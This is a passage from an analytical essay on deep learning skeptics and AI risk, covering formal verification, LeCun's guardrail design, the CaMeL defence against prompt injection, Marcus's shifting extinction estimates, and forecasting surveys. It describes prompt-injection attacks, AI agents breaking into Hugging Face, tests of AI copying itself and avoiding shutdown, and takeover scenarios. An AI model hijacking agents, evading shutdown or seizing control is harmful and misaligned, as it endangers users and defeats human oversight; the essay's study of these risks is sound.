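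The main objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, and that the threats people care about most are too complicated to model in enough detail. A few numbers can describe a water tank, but proving that a new molecule will harm nobody would require a model of the human body, and proving that an advertising campaign will not destabilise a country would require a model of a society. Supporters hope that AI will help write such models, but people would then have to check them.

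Writing the specification is just as difficult, because "harm" has no agreed mathematical definition. A proof about one company's system also doesn't constrain other companies, or a thief who copies the weights and runs them without the verifier.

These objections are much weaker for narrow uses. Engineers already have good models of power grids and aircraft, and they can define unacceptable states in terms of voltage or distance. A guarantee that an AI controller will never push a grid outside its safe range would be worth having, even if nobody can prove anything about AI's effects on society. But to show that general intelligence would be safe, a skeptic needs a proof that nobody knows how to produce.

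### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun's "objective-driven" design also separates the part that proposes actions from the part that evaluates them, although it is not neurosymbolic in Marcus's sense because its world model is a neural network. The system generates several plans, predicts the result of each and calculates a penalty for it, then carries out the plan with the lowest penalty. A guardrail is an extra penalty that engineers build in and that training cannot change.

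Suppose a household robot brings coffee by whichever route has the lowest total penalty. The fastest route has a penalty of 1 for time, but it passes so close to a toddler that a guardrail adds 50. The robot therefore takes a longer route with a penalty of 4 for time and none from the guardrail. LeCun argues that a user could not talk such a machine out of its guardrails, as people often do with chatbots, because it can choose actions only by minimising these penalties.

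When Marcus called LeCun's case for obedient machines circular, he was criticizing a general argument about dominance rather than this design, which at least has a definite place for control. But Byrnes argued that the design could lead to controllable AI only if somebody worked out how to specify costs that make a machine care about people, a hard technical problem that LeCun had left open.

Human welfare is harder to measure than the distance to a toddler. Byrnes imagines a machine whose cost function gives lower values when people seem pleased with it. The machine straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, and in their delirium they keep thanking it. He guesses that the relevant drives in the human brain would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

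Fixed guardrails can also conflict with a machine that learns. The cost calculation has to read the world model's internal signals to tell, for example, whether a child is nearby. As the world model learns, the meaning of those signals can shift, and a fixed guardrail may then respond to the wrong thing. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might meet Byrnes's objections. One idea from the same debate is to let the world model change slowly enough for people and checking tools to keep up, perhaps hardly at all over five years. A company whose competitors had faster-learning systems would have a strong reason to abandon that precaution.

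LeCun's guardrails are also weaker than a shield in one respect, because they give an action a cost that can be outweighed instead of forbidding it outright. If the cost of being late with the coffee rose to 60, the robot in the example would take the route past the toddler.

### The claim of vindication

In July 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because they did better when they could write and run code. He made a similar claim about Astra in 2026. He had used the same kind of evidence in his 2020 paper, pointing out that AlphaGo plays worse without its symbolic search.

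He has a good case on capability. Companies that once hoped to get everything from larger networks now routinely connect them to programming languages, search and proof checkers. But he also called for rich built-in knowledge and explicit models of people, objects and causes, and nobody had to spend 2,000 person-years writing down common sense to make o3 useful. The networks learned to write the programs themselves. This is better evidence for the claim that symbols help than for his account of where they should come from.

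Whether symbols make a system safer depends on how they are used. Code that a model writes and runs is a tool that extends what the model can do without restricting its purpose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used such tools, as did Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign. If Marcus counts such systems as hybrids when they score well, he must also count the ones that break into computers. Their record gives no reason to think that adding symbols makes a model behave better.

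A proof checker can protect against some of a model's errors. Lean, a widely used one, rejects any mathematical proof with an invalid step, however convincing the proof sounds. This removes one of the worst effects of hallucination in mathematics, where correctness has an exact definition. But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. If a person or a model has translated the original problem wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

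CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, allows a direct comparison on a safety measure. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. An unprotected agent may follow them and, for example, send private files to the attacker. In CaMeL, a language model turns the user's request into a short program before it receives any outside text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any transfer the security policy forbids.

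On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. A loss of seven percentage points is small compared with the benefit of a guarantee that training alone has not provided. But the guarantee only stops outsiders from hijacking the agent. It does not help if the user asks for something harmful or the policy permits too much.

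To test Marcus's larger claim, researchers would have to give a language model and a Cyc-like hybrid the same open-ended work and count the harms each caused. Lenat and Marcus reported no such experiment. Their case for trustworthiness rests on how Cyc works rather than a measured safety record.

### Safer and more capable

Marcus recommends hybrid systems as the best route to both general intelligence and trustworthy AI. In 2020 he hoped they might lead to machines that teach themselves, with a child's incomplete understanding of the world but "a powerful talent for acquiring new ideas". If he is right, the research that makes AI more dependable will also remove the weaknesses that reassure other skeptics.

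Hybrids could make general intelligence safer and still raise the total risk by making it more likely to arrive. The earlier formula gave a total risk of 2.9 percent, from a 10 percent chance of general intelligence, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives and a 1 percent chance if it does not. If work on hybrids raised the chance of general intelligence to 40 percent and halved the danger it brings, again using invented numbers, the total would rise to 4.6 percent (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.01). Hybrids would have to cut the danger from 20 percent to less than 6 percent to keep the total at 2.9 percent.

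The result is very different if general intelligence has a 40 percent chance of arriving whichever method is used. Replacing an opaque design with a hybrid that is half as dangerous then lowers the total risk from 8.6 to 4.6 percent. So the case for building hybrids is strongest for people who expect deep learning to succeed, which Marcus does not. Someone who shares his doubts has more reason to worry that hybrids would supply what deep learning lacks for general intelligence.

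Transparency does not resolve this, because a system can pursue a bad goal even when people can see how it reasons. Anyone could read the tank controller's rules and confirm that it was following them while the household went without hot water. People also need time to read the record, and Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning, far more than any team of auditors could examine before the system acted on them. A complete record is very useful for working out what went wrong, but only if people can recover from the first failure.

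Some hybrid research adds much more safety than capability. CaMeL makes an agent slightly less useful but much harder to hijack, and a shield restricts a network's actions without adding to its abilities. Building better reasoning and richer world models into a system adds both safety and capability. A government or charity mainly worried about danger could therefore fund shields, verifiers and security policies now, whether or not Marcus is right about the route to general intelligence. It could require much stronger evidence of safety before funding the rest of his programme.

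## The extinction and catastrophe estimates of deep learning skeptics

How much a government should pay for safety depends partly on how likely a disaster is, and several skeptics have publicly estimated this. Marcus has done so repeatedly. His statements concern different outcomes over different periods, though the headlines make him seem inconsistent. In 2013 he urged people to think about the threat of AI, and in June 2023 he called fears of extinction "overblown". In July 2025 he announced that his estimate had risen "dramatically", and in September 2026 he wrote that a worried television presenter could relax.

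| Date | Outcome | Marcus's judgement | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Threat to humanity's existence | Real but distant | "Many decades off" |
| March 2023 | Mass death, for example from nuclear war | Above zero, with 1 percent as a thought experiment | None given |
| June 2023 | Extinction | Not very concerned | "At least for now" |
| Mid-2023 | Extinction | Unlikely, no figure | About the next hundred years |
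| Mid-2023 | An incident that kills at least 1 percent of people | Much likelier than extinction | None given |
| May 2025 | Extinction | Below 1 percent | None given |
| July 2025 | "p(doom)" | "Maybe 3%" | None given |
| September 2026 | Extinction | Will not happen | By 2030 |

### From chess robots to the debate with Shapira

In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Humans?*, a New Yorker essay, Marcus (2013) suggested that some of the enthusiasm for AI was premature but took the danger seriously. He expected machines to become smarter than people before the end of the century, as 33rd Square's *Artificial Intelligence* (2013) noted. He also repeated the idea that a clever enough machine will seek resources whatever its goal, so a robot built to play chess might want to build a spaceship. In PBS's *In conversation with Gary Marcus on robots and Spike Jonze's Her*, he was unsure whether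 people should be afraid. He wanted work on preventing harm to start early because nobody had proved that machines would stay under control.

In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, Marcus (2014) placed the threat to humanity's existence many decades away. He thought the nearer danger was that people were already giving automated systems a great deal of power, a concern close to what he later called the risk from mediocre AI.

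*Rebooting AI* (2019) is more relaxed about AI danger than Marcus's 2013 essay. Marcus and Davis advised anyone afraid of a robot uprising to close the door, because the robots of the time struggled with doorknobs. This argument from doubt about capability was reasonable for those robots, but it has no bearing on the machines of 2060, so it does not contradict the earlier essay.

Marcus doubted extinction but feared catastrophe in both March and June 2023, although his statements in those months were the sharpest apparent reversal. In March he signed the letter calling for a pause and wrote about terrorists starting a nuclear war. In June he told the news agency AFP that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk" because the scenarios were not very concrete, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He had declined to sign a one-sentence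 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Some of its signatories were building general AI, and he asked why they worked on it if they believed it might end humanity. In the same interview, he said that people might use AI to manipulate markets, that the United States might wrongly blame Russia, and that the dispute might escalate into nuclear war.

Marcus made that distinction explicit in his essay on p(doom), written in mid-2023 after the Senate hearing in May. He took p(doom) to mean the chance that humans go extinct "soon", say within a hundred years. He could not think of a realistic scenario for extinction, but he could think of many that would meet his threshold for catastrophe. In one of them, criminals who have bet on falling share prices use AI to shut down America's power grid and internet, and a false accusation against Russia follows.

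Gary Marcus defended his low estimate for extinction on 15 May 2025 in a debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. In *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira (2025) describes the dispute as a p(doom) of about 50 percent against one of less than 1 percent. Marcus later recalled that at the time he had thought extinction "vanishingly unlikely" but catastrophe likely.

The second half of that recollection is much more alarming than the first. If he was still using his one-percent threshold, and if "likely" meant better than even odds, he was expecting about 80 million deaths. He gave no figure or date for this, and it has received less attention than his estimates of extinction.

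### The rise to 3 percent

Two months after the debate, Marcus raised his p(doom) to "maybe 3%" because he had changed his opinion of the people in charge. He was still unimpressed by deep learning and described Musk's Grok as a long way from AGI.

Marcus listed what it might take to do terrible damage to the planet. He began with a powerful person who has worldwide reach, devoted followers, influence over what people read and leverage over governments. This person would want military contracts, take risks on impulse and be at least recklessly indifferent to humanity. The list also included a powerful, poorly controlled AI system, which he said need not be very smart. He thought Musk fitted the description. Grok's antisemitic outbursts that week were evidence of poor control. The evidence of indifference was Musk's remark at the launch of Grok 4 that AI would most likely be good for humanity,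 but that even if it was not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

In the earlier formula, this leaves P(G), the probability of general intelligence, unchanged and raises P(C|not G), the risk without it. A skeptic can therefore become more worried without changing their view of deep learning.

However, Marcus's explanation is a better reason to expect catastrophe than extinction. Musk hoped to build tens of billions of robots, which could in principle reach people wherever they live, but Marcus put the chance of even a billion this decade near zero, and the chance for the next decade not much higher. He also repeated his view that humans are too resourceful and scattered to wipe out easily. He closed by warning of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", a phrase from Altman's Senate testimony that covers far more than extinction. Some of the increase in his estimate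 may therefore come from counting harms short of extinction as doom.

If he did mean extinction, a 3 percent chance is not reassuring. With about 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 240 million expected deaths, three times his threshold for catastrophe.

### Extinction by 2030

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, supported him and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that many people at AI companies sincerely believed this. But he thought their technical expertise gave them little insight into how the world works, and he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030.

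This is compatible with his July 2025 estimate. A 3 percent risk spread evenly over a hundred years leaves little more than 0.1 percent for the period up to the end of 2030. Someone who believed that could reasonably say that AI is not going to kill everyone by then. Marcus also wrote that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually, so he was not ruling out danger in later decades.

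Of his apparent reversals since 2023, only the one between May and July 2025 is clearly a change of mind about extinction. He said that events had made him update his beliefs. The question itself changed from catastrophe to extinction between March and June 2023, and the September 2026 version added a deadline. His growing alarm between 2019 and 2023 was about misuse rather than extinction.

### Whether humans are too scattered to wipe out

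Marcus's main reason for a low estimate is that people live all over the world, differ genetically and are good at getting out of trouble. He pointed out that Covid-19, though terrible, killed only about one person in a thousand. He expected that even a nuclear war would leave survivors somewhere.

The arithmetic supports him, since an event that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people. Genetic variety helps against disease in particular, because some people may survive a germ that kills most others.

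The protection is strongest when one group's fate has little effect on the others. Suppose 50 isolated communities survive a disaster, and each then has a 90 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all 50 die out is about 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰) if their fates are independent, but 90 percent if a single cause decides all their fates.

A terrorist's virus or an accidental war is probably closer to the first case, since nobody looks for survivors afterwards. A hostile machine might look for them, and a machine would not need to hate people to wipe them out. Yudkowsky fears that a superintelligent machine would use up the earth for its own purposes, much as people have driven many animals to extinction by clearing the land they lived on. Marcus's reason therefore applies well to misuse and accidents, which he considers the most realistic dangers, but less well to the danger that worries Yudkowsky.

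Marcus replied that Yudkowsky's outcome is possible but that nobody has shown it would happen by default. He made the argument again in 2025, when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the Times Literary Supplement. He later said he admired the book as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of how AI would exterminate humanity weak and unconvincing. He wanted somebody to explain how machines would kill every human, even if they were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged. He complained that people who predict extinction know nothing about how wars work.

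When asked for details of how a machine would defeat humanity, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. The comparison supports their claim that the machine would win, but a champion can checkmate an opponent who still has most of their pieces. A machine could likewise take power over the world and leave billions of people alive. To show that people would go extinct, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that the machine would have a use for everything people depend on, or a reason to remove people.

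Marcus's demand is also in some tension with what he wrote in 2023. He admitted that failing to think of a plausible route to extinction while "sitting on my couch" did not mean there was none. He noted that arguments from lack of imagination have a poor record, citing flight and nuclear weapons. The admission matters less for a claim about 2030 than for one about the next hundred years, because four years leave much less time to develop weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

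Living in scattered populations does not protect people from every outcome called "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use the word for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A machine could take control of people across the world without killing any of them. Marcus's estimate would have to be higher under the broader definition, but he has not said by how much.

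### Hofstadter and LeCun

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter became alarmed because he changed his mind about what neural networks can do. In June 2022 he was still mocking them in The Economist. He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter took such answers as a sign that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about.

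A year later, after GPT-4 came out, he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines that rival human intelligence were very far off. He had never expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, because loops are central to his theory of the mind. (A language model does have a loop of sorts, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input.) He now feared that AI would soon leave humanity behind, and that people would understand it as little as cockroaches understand people.

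Hofstadter had been calm because he doubted the technology, and he became worried when he stopped doubting it. If someone's low concern rests on doubts about capability, it should rise when those doubts prove wrong. But Hofstadter gave no probability, and he spoke mostly of humans being eclipsed. Predicting extinction requires a separate argument about what the machines would do.

LeCun has stayed at the other extreme. Axios quotes him as saying that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The probability this implies depends on how likely one thinks a nuclear holocaust is. If the chance is 10 percent this century, "a lot less" could mean 1 percent, the upper end of Marcus's range in May 2025, but if it is 0.1 percent, "a lot less" could mean one in 100,000.

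A serious loss of control over an AI system should raise LeCun's estimate of the probability of extinction more than Marcus's. LeCun is confident mainly because he expects engineers to build machines that obey, whereas Marcus already expects them to fail and counts on enough people surviving the consequences. The Hugging Face break-in is a poor test of LeCun's view because language models carried it out, and he already considers them unsafe. The same behavior from one of his own designs would be much stronger evidence against his view.

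### What the numbers are worth

Estimates from people who are not skeptics vary just as widely. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, according to Axios, and Musk has put it at around 20 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Hinton gave 10 to 20 percent and added that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

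Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore all estimates of extinction risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can also rely on a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to frequency and damage, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters are therefore left with personal judgement. In what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of this kind, the participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 100 or more.

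Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's record on other questions does not justify trusting their estimates of rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. Anna always reports it. Ben does too, except that he reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Anna is the better forecaster, but only about one forecast in a hundred falls in the range where Ben is wrong, and each of those errors lowers his score very little, so luck on the other forecasts hides the difference. To be 95 percent sure of Anna coming out ahead would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

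They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen, which encourages high guesses. (It is a weak incentive for extinction itself, since nobody would be left to hand out the penalty.)

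When a forecaster is very uncertain, the average of the possible risks can be far higher than the middle value. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 percent, the middle value is 0.1 percent but the average is about 3.4 percent. The standard scoring rules reward people for reporting the average, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what most people mean by a belief. For decisions, though, the average is usually the right figure, just as someone who buys fire insurance has to allow for the chance that the house is much more flammable than it looks.

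The argument applies directly to Marcus's 3 percent estimate. He described how a disaster might happen but gave no calculation that would yield 3 percent rather than 0.3 or 10. However, he had already answered the broader objection in 2023, when he wrote that it confuses what people can know with what is likely to happen. Nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from synthetic biology either, but he thinks governments should still take precautions against one.

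A decade earlier, Marcus had also described biases that push the other way. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2013), he argued that people take vague, distant risks too lightly because they respond more to vivid information than to abstract information and because they discount the future. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk from AI. They find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive and set them aside because, they argue, people who want to restrict everyone's freedom have to justify their numbers.

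That is a claim about the burden of proof, and it does not show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They could drop this claim and keep their rule about the burden of proof, but the rule favours whoever is already building AI. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who doubts the predictions of doom as much as they do. She says the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. The people carrying the risk could fairly ask the companies for a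 justification too.

Véliz also thinks forecasters disagree so widely because they are "clueless", and that their predictions therefore reveal little about the world. Yet she thinks the lower predictions are probably closer to the truth. It is hard to hold both views without evidence from outside the forecasts.

Readers also can't tell from a single number what the forecaster assumes people will do about the danger. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the earth and governments were certain to send a mission to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. LeCun assumed careful engineering when he gave his low figure. The researcher Katja Grace, whom Marcus quoted with approval, put the overall probability of doom at 19 percent, warned that she might change her estimate the next day, and stressed that different actions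 would change the actual odds.

Officials may not even interpret the same number the same way. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist and put her p(doom) at 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower.

Much of what Marcus asks governments to do would pass their test anyway. In July 2025 he called for legal liability, audits and standards of malpractice, all of which would be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero. In October 2026 he argued that industry self-regulation was not enough because AI would cause deaths, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. A halt to AI development, like the pause he supported in 2023, is much harder to defend without an estimate of the risk. It would delay medicines and other benefits,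 so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes.

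## What surveys show about beliefs on capability and concern about risk

Marcus doubts deep learning but still expects trouble, while Hofstadter began to worry only when he lost his doubts. A handful of well-known people cannot show which pattern is more common. Finding out requires asking a larger group both what AI will be able to do and how dangerous it will be, then comparing the answers, which few researchers have done.

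In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion brought the two groups no closer. Scott Alexander and others suspected that many participants had never fully absorbed the arguments, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with only 22 people and far more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second project.

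### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom it expected to put that risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group. "Skeptic" here means someone who doubts the danger, whether or not they also doubt deep learning.

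The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks they also held a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. They and the researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that would change participants' estimates if they happened, usually by 2030. Participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones.

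The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
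| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| "Powerful AI" exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows over 15% in a single year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Persuasion explained little of the small change in estimates on the main question. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

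When the question changed to the death of 60 percent of humanity, the skeptics' median estimate rose about eightfold but stayed far below the concerned group's. The groups were therefore not only disagreeing about whether a few people would survive somewhere remote, which is Marcus's main reason for thinking extinction unlikely.

### Low concern without low expectations

The two groups gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would arrive this century. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, which is close to many definitions of AGI. The skeptics gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving but put the risk of existential catastrophe near one in a thousand. Their low risk estimate therefore came mostly from a low P(C|G), the term in the earlier formula for the probability of catastrophe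 if general intelligence arrives.

They gave several reasons: many separate things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is difficult, nobody has shown that AI systems would want to, and people would probably respond to the danger in time. None of these reasons depends on deep learning failing to reach general intelligence.

Doubt about capability did affect how quickly the skeptics expected change. Some thought AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs, or much better robots, before it could threaten humanity. They also expected that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with driverless cars. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed was 20 percent, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group.

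The skeptics mostly placed the danger later instead of ruling it out. Participants estimated the chance of severe harm from AI, which covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The skeptics' median estimates were 7.6 percent for the years before 2100, 12 percent for the next century, and 20 percent for the eight centuries after that. The concerned group's medians for the same periods were 35, 3, and 1 percent. As many participants stressed, no forecaster has a track record on questions about the year 3000, so these figures describe the participants' outlook and are poor evidence about the future.

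### Why near-term evidence would settle so little

To measure how useful a crux was, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. They then calculated what the participant's estimate of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A concerned participant with the alias Riley gave this finding a 55 percent chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 35 percent if it happened. Riley's overall estimate was 30 percent, which implies a risk of about 24 percent if it did not happen (0.55 × 35 + 0.45 × 24 ≈ 30). A skeptic with the alias Flint gave the finding a 1 percent chance, and it would have raised Flint's estimate only from 1.1 to 1.3 percent.

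If every skeptic is paired with every concerned participant, the median pair by this measure could expect the answer to narrow their gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Some pairs could expect it to narrow much more.

Part of the reason is that someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent cannot also think it more than 10 percent likely that they will one day put it at 1 percent, because their present estimate would then be too low. The skeptics did say that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory had. The Hugging Face break-in, three years later, is much closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen at the time.

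General progress in AI was a weak crux. Flint thought it 75 percent likely that by 2030 a robot would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1 percent whether or not it could. Yael, from the concerned group, gave the robot only a 33 percent chance but would have raised the estimated risk from 17.5 to 21 percent if it succeeded. Flint expected more from the technology than Yael did, but was less worried about it.

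The participants disagreed about whether greater AI capability should raise or lower their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If AI made the world economy grow by more than 15 percent in a year, ten of the 22 would have thought catastrophe more likely, eight would have thought it less likely, and four would not have changed their estimates. Some reasoned that AI this useful would also be dangerous, and others that people could not get such growth from AI they had failed to control.

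The project shows that thoughtful people can expect very capable AI this century and still worry little about its dangers, so low concern is not by itself a sign of low expectations. It cannot show how common any of these views is, because the institute chose the participants for their disagreement and only 22 people took part.

### Researchers who doubt current methods

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used one questionnaire to ask about both AI capability and concern about risk. He emailed it to 1,090 people, mainly those who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 percent (111 people) replied, rating their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

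Only 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. The averages for each profession look like support for a link between the two:

| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

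The safety researchers had the most faith in current methods and were also the most worried. But all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (3.57 is 25 ÷ 7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge. People also choose to work on AI safety because they are worried, and then work with colleagues who expect rapid progress, so the two beliefs could occur together in that profession without either causing the other.

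A better test would compare individuals. Field's diagram of the strongest correlations between beliefs does not include the statement about existing paradigms. Agreement that the risks are overstated correlated with the beliefs that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own and that people can always switch it off. This hints that views about control matter more to these experts than views about the method, though a survey with so few respondents could easily have missed a moderate link.

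Field attributes this to unfamiliarity. He found that 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers (0.23²). The correlation may also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about such ideas.

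He ran a small experiment on this. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents then rated the statements again, and their opinions barely changed. A brief passage is a weak treatment, but the institute's skeptics did not change their minds either, although they had spent 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the case for concern well. Ignorance of the arguments therefore cannot be the main reason they were not more concerned.

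The argument from capability doubt appears in its simplest form in the written comments in Field's survey. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another agreed that neural networks would never produce AGI but warned against using them where they are unsuitable, such as in direct control of a vehicle. This view is close to Marcus's. A third thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

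Doubt about current methods was much more widespread in a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 percent of the survey's 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities and just over half in North America. "Current approaches" covers more than language models, but the question set no date and did not cover methods that nobody has invented yet. It therefore measures belief in premise 2 but not in premise 3.

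In the AAAI survey, about 77 percent of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered the question about scaling, which 76 percent doubted, at least 53 percent doubted scaling and also chose the more cautious priority (76 + 77 − 100). That would mean most doubters did not treat their doubt as a reason to stop thinking about risk. But someone could choose that priority with biased hiring software in mind and still consider a catastrophe nearly impossible.

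### Timing and concern

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, 15 percent of those they contacted. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey.

If expecting AGI later makes people less worried, expecting it sooner should make them more worried, but concern hardly changed. The median probability that future AI advances would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 percent in both years, and the mean rose only from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. On a second question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. Respondents answered that question on the assumption that such machines would exist,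 so their answers estimate P(C|G) and should not depend much on when the machines arrive. The first question included no such assumption, but it also had no deadline, and someone who has always expected AGI eventually has little reason to raise an estimate that covers all future time when the expected date becomes earlier.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years, and the median answer was again 5 percent. A 20-year limit might have revealed a link with timing that a 100-year limit is too long to show.

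Answers about timing also depend heavily on wording. Among respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people, the typical answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation. The same researcher could therefore look like a capability skeptic under one wording and an enthusiast under another. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing of the extinction questions.

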